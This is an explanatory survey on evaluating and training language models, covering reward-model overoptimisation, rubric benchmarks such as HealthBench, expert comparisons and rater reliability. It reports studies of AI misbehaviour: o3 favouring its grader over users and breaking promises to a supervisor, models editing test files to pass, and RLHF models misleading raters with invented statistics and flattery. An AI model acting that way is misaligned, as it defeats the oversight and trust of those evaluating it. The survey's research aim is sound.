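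In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' ratings and then overoptimised against it. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not publish the measurements needed to show whether approval rose and then fell as training went on. OpenAI may instead have given the ratings too much weight, in which case even a little training would have made the model more flattering. OpenAI also didn't report how many users disliked the update, and its decision to withdraw the update seems to have relied partly on its own standards for how a model should behave.

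### Siding with the grader

A model that can reason about its own training may learn to aim directly for whatever its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, gives an example in which a user asked a version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number. The model answered 4 when stray text in the prompt showed a grader that rewarded even numbers.

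Reward-seeking is usually hard to detect, because a model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its users whenever the grader rewards what users want. Researchers cannot reliably expose it by describing a conflict between the two in the prompt, since the model may recognise the test. In one such trial, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

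The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, instead taught models false facts about what different parties wanted. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company style guides, and trained two copies of the same model on them. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded programming style A and users who preferred style B. The other copy's documents reversed the two. The measure of reward-seeking is

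$$\text{grader gap}=P(A\mid\text{grader wants }A,\text{ users want }B)-P(A\mid\text{grader wants }B,\text{ users want }A)$$

where P(A | …) is how often a copy with those documents writes in style A. If the first copy uses style A in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning aimed at improving its abilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's advantage over users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law grew as training went on. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to everybody's wishes. The increase was pronounced in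 two of the four main sets of tasks, but results were mixed in the other two.

Another experiment tested the model's honesty when the grader's criteria conflicted with the wishes of OpenAI's leadership. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a tool it needed to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when the documents reversed these preferences. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The pattern was similar in a task that put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

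The researchers checked the method on models with known aims. It correctly identified models trained to please a grader or OpenAI's leadership, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They also tested a model that Redwood Research had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on programming tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points on one question of style, compared with 33 for the original model.

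The evidence of a rise during training comes from a single run of one model, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers also had to revise their documents extensively before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the documents did not change its behaviour. Since the run aimed to improve o3's abilities, it provides little evidence about whether training on people's preferences has the same effect.

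### Whether the training measure can certify the result

A measure used for training can sometimes also show whether the training worked. If a program checks correctly whether an answer equals 17 × 24, a model's high score shows that it gets such problems right, however hard the developer trained it to do so. Training against an imperfect proxy can also bring real improvements. InstructGPT learned from a reward model that predicted raters' choices only about 70% of the time, and people still preferred its answers to GPT-3's.

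A developer can't tell from the proxy score alone whether a model has really improved. In Gans's example, a proxy score of 0.617 goes with the highest true quality in the table, while a slightly higher score of 0.634 goes with a model worse than the untrained one. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted can predict where true quality will peak, but fitting them takes gold scores, which in practice would have to come from people. A check with a definite right answer can also fail if the model can tamper with it. The models that Redwood Research trained had learned to edit the files containing the tests.

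Evaluating the model with a different proxy helps only if that proxy makes different mistakes from the one used in training. A second reward model trained on the same labels will probably overrate many of the same answers. Reward-seeking would make evaluation even less reliable, because a model that behaves well whenever it expects to be graded could do well on any test it recognised.

Human evaluation isn't always enough either. The users in OpenAI's A/B test were giving the kind of approval that the new training had already rewarded. A better check would have measured something else, such as whether users were still glad of the advice a month later. For ordinary questions, where people can judge an answer on the spot, a modest number of new labels can reveal a serious decline. With 400 comparisons between the new model and an earlier version, the margin of error on the win rate is about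 five percentage points. The developer should keep some labels for a final test, because using the same ones to choose between versions would inflate the winner's score, as with the private variants on Arena.

### Fresh labels, limits and several reward models

Collecting new labels during training can also improve the proxy. In Gans's example, only about 20 of every 1,000 answers from the untrained model are the third answer, so a proxy learns little about it. When β falls to 0.005, the third answer makes up about 690 of every 1,000. Raters who compared a sample of these answers would soon expose the proxy's mistake, and the developer could train a new reward model on their judgments.

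Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score becomes

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k)$$

The extra term, bd ln k, means that going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The formula assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together. The researchers had not tested these assumptions, and they expected the formula to fail if the rounds were too short. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived might not apply here, because they assumed that the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance.

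New labels do not help if the raters keep making the same mistake. ChatGPT's users kept supplying new ratings, and more ratings would probably have made the model more agreeable. Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of Gao's co-authors, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Someone else judging the answer to the message about quitting a job would have less reason to enjoy the flattery, but would also know less about what the user wanted.

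The developer can instead limit how far training moves the model. Gans recommends a stronger penalty when the proxy may be wrong. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early and did not produce a better model at any given distance. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Either way, the developer has to know when to stop. A limit on KL divergence is a crude safeguard, because a small, targeted change can alter a model's behaviour a great deal. In Gans's example, switching to the worst answer takes a divergence of only 3.9, less than picking the best of 1,000 answers does.

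Using several reward models may catch mistakes that one would miss, depending on how the developer combines them. Suppose a second model scores Gans's three answers 0.60, 0.50 and 0.59. Averaging the two models' scores still puts the worst answer first, at 0.615 against 0.61 for the best. Taking the lower of the two scores for each answer puts the best one first, at 0.60 against 0.59 for the worst. OpenAI used several signals to train GPT-4o, but it gave each a weight, so high ratings from users could make up for a poor score on another signal.

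Taking the lowest score from a group of reward models does not protect against an error they all share, and it can reject a good answer that one of them wrongly scores low. Aouad and colleagues cite research in which such groups reduced overoptimisation, including a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, which concluded that the groups do not eliminate it.

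## Stating preferences for tasks with no answer key

Reward models learn people's preferences from examples of their choices. A developer could instead write the preferences down and have a judge model check answers against them. This is hard for open-ended tasks such as writing letters of condolence.

### Why criteria are hard to write in advance

A list of criteria has to leave room for good answers its author didn't think of. For example, a funny story about her husband might comfort a widow more than anything on the list. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) warns that a judge model that can't look things up may penalise a valid approach it doesn't know. A person marking from a fixed list can make the same mistake.

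Criteria also depend on the situation and on each other. A joke may suit a letter to an old friend but not one to a customer. The friend might welcome either a joke or an account of a man's last hours, but not both in the same letter.

People also revise their criteria once they see real answers. They may work out their standards only when they have something to judge, just as they often construct a preference when they have to choose. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine people who build products with language models use EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic tests. The answers to be tested came from GPT-3.5, which had picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets. Participants set criteria and graded some of the answers as good or bad. For each criterion,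 EvalGen then wrote several tests and kept the one that best matched the grades.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One of them twice gave a bad grade to an acceptable answer to stay consistent with earlier grades.

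Participants could also mean different things by the same criterion. All of them wanted to keep hashtags out of the answers. One took this to mean that the model should not extract Nike from "#Nike" at all, while another objected only to the # symbol. The tool searched for the symbol in both cases, and the results matched only the second person's grades.

The study had only nine participants, and each used the tool for at most 40 minutes, so their criteria might have settled with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because participants were adapting their criteria to one model's answers, and another model would make different mistakes. The answers in this task were also close to checkable, so people would probably revise their criteria at least as much when judging condolence letters.

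Some of these revisions are improvements, but others may not be. Someone who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake would probably have objected to that mistake all along. Relaxing "all" to "most", however, may lower the standard to what the model can manage. A developer could check for lowered standards by mixing in answers from a better model and having people grade the early answers again.

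### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric turns written criteria into a number. Here is a short one for condolence letters:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Mentions something specific about the person who died | +5 |
| Offers practical help | +3 |
| Dwells on the writer's own troubles | −4 |

The grader, a person or a judge model, decides whether the letter meets each criterion. The score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the most it could have earned:

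$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_j w_j m_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Here w_j is the number of points for criterion j, and m_j is 1 if the letter meets it and 0 if not. A letter that recalls the dead man's garden and then describes the writer's divorce meets the first and third criteria. It earns 5 − 4 = 1 of the 8 available points, or 12.5%. A letter that only offers to cook dinner earns 3 of 8, or 37.5%.

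This rubric would give a letter the same score even if the letter got the dead man's name wrong. Adding a criterion about names could catch that error, but nobody can list every possible mistake.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If the penalty were −1 instead of −4, the letter about the garden would score 4 of 8 and beat the offer of dinner. Few mourners could say which penalty is right. A developer could estimate the weights from people's choices between whole letters, but that would require new human labels.

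Adding up points also works only if each criterion counts the same whatever else the letter contains. Suppose a joke is worth 2 points on its own and an account of the last hours is worth 2, but a letter with both is worth only 1. That letter would score 4 under the rubric. The rubric's author could subtract 3 points when both appear, but with ten criteria there are 45 pairs to consider, and larger combinations can matter too.

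Some qualities of a letter, such as its tone, depend on the whole text. A rubric can include them through a criterion like "sounds sincere", but the grader then has to judge the letter as a whole, much as a rater without a rubric would. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites assessment research showing that vague criteria can lead raters to interpret the same rubric differently or fall back on overall impressions.

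### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this method to 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain more than 48,000 criteria in total, each worth between −10 and +10 points. A judge model checks whether an answer meets each criterion in its conversation's rubric.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a guide to a version of the benchmark that other developers can run, illustrates the scoring with the example of a woman who has type 2 diabetes and is afraid of starting insulin. An answer earns 7 points for instructions on monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles, 5 for explaining why people need insulin and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. An answer that did everything right but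 invented one fact would score 14 of 22, or 64%. An answer with no invented facts that covered only monitoring and consulting the doctor would score 50%. Which answer is better for her depends on what was invented, but the penalty is always 8 points.

Physicians writing without AI scored 13% on HealthBench, compared with 49% for OpenAI's models of April 2025. The models may have given better advice, or the physicians may have written short replies while the rubrics rewarded covering many points. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, and only 8% communication quality. A 2026 follow-up, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases built on clinicians' own questions and adjusts scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026).

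OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians' verdicts on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 of these verdicts from 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. The physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so a grader that always did so would agree with them 77% of the time. OpenAI used a measure called macro F1, which exposes such a grader. It starts from

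$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

For "met" verdicts, precision is the share of the grader's "met" verdicts that physicians agree with, and recall is the share of physicians' "met" verdicts that the grader also gives. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that always gives "met" has an F1 of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 is about 0.44. GPT-4.1 had a macro F1 of 0.709 and agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

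This check did not cover the thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations. It also tested only whether the grader applied criteria as physicians would, not whether the criteria were the right ones.

Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that little of this came from some physicians being stricter than others. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, but no higher when the medical question itself was uncertain. Adding context might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

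Such disagreements can greatly change the score of a single answer. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians applied the same rubrics to 78 cases. They agreed on about three-quarters of the criteria, but their scores for the same answer differed by an average of 23.5 percentage points. Averaging over thousands of conversations removes much of this noise, but not a consistent difference in strictness. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 was a stricter judge than one the researchers had aligned with physicians, and marked fewer criteria as met for every model.

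### Errors that the rubric does not mention

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how often medical rubrics miss serious mistakes. They took OpenAI o3's answers to questions from HealthBench and two other benchmarks and had another model insert one error into each, such as a wrong dose or an invented study. They then scored both versions with the original rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

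The original and altered answers most often got the same score. If a tie counts as half a win, the original beat the altered answer 59.9% of the time on HealthBench, compared with 50% for guessing. The result was close to guessing on HealthBench Professional, whose rubrics average about two criteria per question instead of eleven. In one example, a hundredfold error in a dose did not change the score.

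The reviewers strongly agreed that wrong doses mattered, yet the rubrics were especially poor at catching them. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer might fail to send a patient to hospital, but can't list every wrong number it might contain. Criteria that named specific facts did much better. In a separate experiment with hard-to-spot errors, removing those criteria raised the share of ties from 4% to 39%.

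Farrow and colleagues also had a model search for evidence on each claim. It flagged the inserted error in about 78% of 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody had checked whether those claims were true. Since the researchers inserted the errors themselves, the study doesn't show how often models make such errors on their own.

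### Training on rubric scores

Developers have started using rubric scores instead of a reward model's scores as rewards in training. Farrow and colleagues report that two such projects, OpenRubrics and RubricHub, improved results on HealthBench. But HealthBench also uses rubrics for scoring, so it could miss some of the same errors as the rubrics used in training.

They also cite a 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which training on rubric scores made answers more complete but less factual. This looks like overoptimisation. A model earns points for each rubric item it covers and loses none for errors outside the criteria, so training encourages it to write more but not to check the extra material.

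A developer can read a rubric, which gives it one advantage over an ordinary reward model. If a bad answer scores well, the developer can find out why and add a criterion. But somebody has to notice the bad answer first, and further training may then expose another gap in the rubric.

### Asking experts to choose

Experts can compare whole pieces of work without writing any criteria. OpenAI researchers used this approach in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of professional tasks. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by people with an average of 14 years' experience. A task might require a legal document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and would typically take an expert about seven hours.

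For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and people. Each comparison took more than an hour. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the human expert 47.6% of the time. Claude tended to do well on appearance, such as the layout of slides, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The experts took both into account without anyone having to decide beforehand how many points a good layout was worth.

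The researchers also trained an automated grader to make these comparisons. They recorded a verdict as 1 if it favoured the model's work, 0 if it favoured the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For a human verdict H and an automated verdict A on the same work,

$$\text{agreement}=1-|H-A|$$

Opposite choices count as 0 and a tie against a choice counts as 0.5, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The automated grader's average agreement with experts was 66%, compared with 71% between experts. Its improvement over 50% was therefore about three-quarters of another expert's.

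The grader was based on GPT-5, and its grades matched experts' grades less often when it judged work by OpenAI's more capable models. This could be because model judges favour their own answers, a bias that researchers have found elsewhere. The grader also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, in some cases because it had no internet access. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts to grade the work.

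A choice between two pieces of work does not show how bad the rejected one is. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they rated about 3% of its work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's work. In about 23% of ratings, the experts preferred GPT-5's work. A rubric with a heavy penalty for dangerous errors could separate the catastrophic cases from the merely weaker ones, if its author had foreseen those errors.

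### Management decisions

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had experts judge the same answers in three ways. 47 experts wrote 413 questions about European business decisions, based on cases from their own careers, and six models answered each question. Two experts scored every answer from 1 to 5 on five general qualities, such as reasoning and communication. They also checked each answer against a list of 5 to 10 requirements specific to the question, and ranked all the answers. The evaluation took more than 4,000 hours.

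The researchers counted a question as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 out of 5 and met at least 60% of the checklist. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the models, solved 56.9%. Human experts answered 33 of the questions and solved 92.4% of those.

The comparison favours the humans in two ways. They were answering their own questions, for which they had also written the checklists. All the question writers also had to revise their questions and checklists, about 30 times on average, until a small model met no more than 60% of the requirements. The humans' lead over Fable 5 on the general qualities was much smaller, at 4.33 to 4.14. Still, experts who did not know which answer was human ranked it first 74% of the time, so the humans probably had a real advantage.

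The experts often disagreed about the order of the answers. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings as the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two experts' rankings had a τ of 0.34, so they agreed on about 67% of pairs. Rankings based on the checklists agreed more, with a τ of 0.43, which suggests that specific requirements leave less room for personal judgement.

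The researchers then had DeepSeek v4-Pro act as a judge and do the same evaluation:

| Model | Average quality score: experts | Average quality score: judge | Checklist met: experts | Checklist met: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
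| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

The judge ranked the models in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences. Its quality scores for the best and worst models were 1.82 points apart, compared with 1.10 for the experts' scores. A developer could have used this judge to pick the best model, but not to decide whether a model was good enough. The judge put Mistral Large's average below the pass mark of 3, while the experts put it just above.

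The judge's rankings agreed with those of individual experts (τ = 0.47) more than the experts' rankings agreed with each other. Arnal and colleagues call this an artefact of the exaggerated scores, but that can't fully explain it, because τ depends only on the order of the answers, which stretching the scores would not change. More likely, the judge is closer to the average expert's taste than most individual experts are. They tested only one judge, and others might not exaggerate in the same way.

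### Written principles

Developers can also write general principles and leave a model to apply them. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way to train on such principles in *Constitutional AI* (2022):

1. The model answers a prompt that invites harm, criticises its answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers.

2. A model compares pairs of new answers and chooses the one that fits a principle better.

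3. The developer trains a reward model on these choices and uses it for reinforcement learning, as with InstructGPT.

The choices in the second step, known as AI feedback, replaced human labels for harm. The researchers still used human labels for helpfulness and had people compare the finished models.

A HealthBench rubric lists what an answer to one particular prompt should contain, whereas a principle applies to every prompt. A principle therefore covers cases that nobody foresaw, but gives less guidance in each. For example, "Be considerate to the bereaved" applies to any condolence letter, but doesn't settle whether a particular letter should include a joke.

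OpenAI's main document of this kind is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's "formal framework for model behavior". OpenAI reorganised it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover.

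OpenAI also retired much of its detailed style guidance and added guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This makes sense if the right criteria depend on the situation, since any fixed style rule will be wrong for some users. But a program that can check whether an answer has more than three headings can't check whether the answer shows care.

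### Checking that a model follows its principles

OpenAI acknowledges that its current models don't yet fully reflect its new Model Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. To measure how far they fall short, a tester needs a set of prompts, an interpretation of what the Spec requires for each, and a way to judge the answers.

For an earlier version of its Model Spec, OpenAI used prompts written by AI and reviewed by experts, along with scenarios covering routine and complex cases. It also ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. Such tests can only find problems that the prompts bring out, as OpenAI learned from its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

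The choice of prompts can also make a model look more faithful than it is. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new Spec's examples have "overdetermined answers" and don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. A test built from similar examples would be too easy. Suppose 90 of 100 prompts have an obvious answer and the other ten are hard choices between two answers. A model that got all the easy ones right and guessed at random on the rest would score about 95%.

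For the hard cases, several people could read the Spec and decide independently which of two answers fits it better. If they mostly agree, the tester can use their verdicts as an answer key. If they agree no more often than people who have never read it, the text probably doesn't settle the case, and nobody can say whether the model followed it. A judge model would be cheaper than human readers, but it might misread a passage in the same way as the model it was judging, especially if one developer trained both.

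A model that passed this test would be following what OpenAI wrote, but the developer would still have to ask users whether they liked the result.

### When several answers are equally good

Some prompts have several answers that people like equally on average. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied such cases using a large collection of open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots. Twenty-five people rated each item in a sample, and the paper compared their ratings with scores from reward models and judge models. The scores tracked people's ratings less well when answers were of similar quality or when people disagreed about an answer.

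Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when answers are similar in quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of s, and the judge makes unrelated errors with a standard deviation of e, the correlation between its scores and true quality is

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

With s at 1 and e at 0.75, the correlation is 0.8. If the answers are so similar that s is only 0.3, the same judge's correlation falls to 0.37. Its errors are the same size, but they are now larger than the differences between the answers. Choosing the worse answer then makes little difference, at least to the average reader.

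The loss can be much larger when people disagree. Suppose half of readers rate a poem 9 out of 10 and half rate it 1, while everyone rates another poem 5. Both average 5, so a judge that predicted averages perfectly would score them the same. But a reader who loved the first poem would lose 4 points by getting the second.

*Artificial Hivemind* also reported that different language models give very similar answers to open-ended prompts. In its best-known example, it described the answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" as falling into two clusters. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined this example in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the answers did not fit that description. They also object that the original study compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which would differ more anyway. Some of the similarity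 remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the effect is real. Their objections concern how varied the answers are and do not affect the finding about judges and reward models.

They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Zhang and colleagues had found the same when they asked a model for answers reflecting different values. A developer who can't tell which of several good poems a user would like could therefore show the user a few different ones and let them choose without explaining why.

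## Judging work that people find hard to assess

A reader can say which of several poems she likes, but she may not be able to tell whether a program has a hidden bug or whether a proposed experiment would work, even if a lot depends on the answer. In such cases her judgment is weak evidence of what she would want if she knew more, and a model trained on many such judgments may learn to give answers that merely look right.

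### Raters who approve wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two tasks with known answers, so they could count the raters' mistakes. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Raters saw the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Raters had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The 35 raters in the first task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and the ten programmers in the second were students of computer science or electronic engineering. Raters in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts.

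The researchers then applied RLHF to small models with 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in a larger set. This imitated their raters, who had relied on two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study.

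| | Change in how often raters approved the output | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on verdicts about arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

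The models barely improved at either task, although raters approved their work more often. In the first row, raters' judgments after training were less accurate than random guessing.

Readers used the full three minutes with both versions of the model, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the model argued consistently for one side and used convincing quotations or invented statistics as support. Its programs became harder to read and had fewer of the obvious errors that raters looked for. One of the trained model's programs passed every test that a rater wrote, but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, but failed the rater's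 first test.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models got better at the tasks and their mistakes misled raters far less often. So the problem was what the original training had rewarded.

People were able to answer the reading questions, since the answer key came from people who had no time limit. More time might have removed much of the effect, but the researchers did not vary the limits. The programming result is weaker evidence about RLHF because the reward only simulated human verdicts. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update later showed that a widely used model could also get users' approval for bad answers, although its flattery was easier to spot than a hidden bug.

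### Asking experts to compare research proposals

Some work has no answer key, even for people with plenty of time to assess it. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied one example, proposals for AI safety research. Some researchers hope to automate this research, and an automated researcher would need to recognise which projects are worth doing.

The team began with 93 proposals people had written for an Anthropic fellowship programme. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them, and the team discarded the poor questions and added some of its own. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions.

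Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety rated the new proposals. Four of them read the proposals for each question, gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, and described their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The team could therefore check how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair:

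| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and filtering for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which fell slightly across all preferences. Even the rise from 59% to 68% could be chance, because each figure comes from only about 70 comparisons. The clearest difference is between confident and less confident researchers after discussion. Talking to a colleague may have helped mainly by showing people when they had good reason to be sure.

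Agreement was higher still, at 83%, when a confident researcher's scores for two proposals differed by at least two points. But only 18 such pairs remained, so the team added pairs of proposals written for different questions. Often nobody outside the original discussion had rated both proposals in one of these added pairs, so the team drew each proposal's score from researchers who had rated it separately. Limiting each proposal to ten pairs left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

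These figures come from cases in which somebody felt sure and saw a large difference. Two researchers choosing between an ordinary pair of proposals would agree much less often.

### How models did on the proposals

The team tested 19 models, which matched the researchers' preferences between 41% and 60% of the time, with Claude Fable 5 doing best. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the test can't reliably rank the models. If all 19 had guessed independently at random, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Still, there is some evidence of real skill, because Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it did more reasoning, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time.

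Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The models' low scores may partly reflect a consistent difference in standards between them and the researchers. The instructions told both not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did anyway. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs from different questions but, by inference, on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Removing the question from the prompt raised models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points, so part of the gap between models and people may be easy to close.

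Critics of the test object that neither side had enough time. For every 15 proposals, the researchers had 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion with a colleague, or about ten minutes per proposal. Each model worked alone and wrote a few thousand tokens at most. Either side might do better with a day to read the related research.

More time would resolve only some disagreements. The team recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work. Careful reading could fix all of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment might settle these. But in 21% the researchers weighted importance, novelty and practicality differently, and neither was mistaken.

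Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels show what ten researchers expected, not which projects would have succeeded. A model that predicted the labels perfectly could replace those researchers' judgments, but it would also repeat their mistakes.

### Labels from conference reviewers

Conference reviews offer far more labels, because thousands of researchers have already written them. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built *SoundnessBench* from 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They kept papers whose reviewers agreed and gave clearly high or low scores for soundness, meaning whether the methods could support the conclusions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 641 of them sound by the reviewers' scores and 458 unsound.

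Twelve models judged the proposals. With a standard prompt, they approved on average 91.8% of the sound proposals and 74.0% of the unsound ones. When the prompt told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, approvals fell to 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones.

The strict prompt did not help on average. The average of p + q − 1, which is higher for a more informative judge, was about 0.18 with the standard prompt and 0.16 with the strict one. But the effect varied widely between models. About half got better at telling the two kinds of proposal apart, including Claude Opus 4.6, which improved from 0.25 to 0.39. GPT-5.4, the best judge with the standard prompt, rejected everything with the strict one.

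Models did detect obvious faults. When the researchers altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%.

The labels are imperfect because the reviewers saw more than the models did. A reviewer who reads that a method failed on half the datasets may give the whole study a lower score for soundness, even if nothing in the plan would have revealed the problem. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. On these, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals that the researchers called unsound, almost the same as the 65.3% for those that the reviewers had rated low. The models were therefore about equally lenient whichever group's judgments are used as labels.

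The two groups often disagreed, though. The published scores imply that they gave the same verdict on about 80% of the 327 proposals, with a kappa of about 0.53. Of the roughly 119 proposals that reviewers had rated highly, the experts called about 50 unsound. Good results may have reassured the reviewers, or the experts may have been stricter. Having a second expert assess each proposal would have helped to separate these explanations and shown how well people can do the task.

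Reviewers' scores can show that models approve many plans specialists would criticise, but not that a rejected plan would have failed or that an approved one was worth the money, since a sound experiment may answer a question nobody cares about. The researchers also excluded papers with middling scores, which are probably the hardest to judge.

### Failures that can be measured

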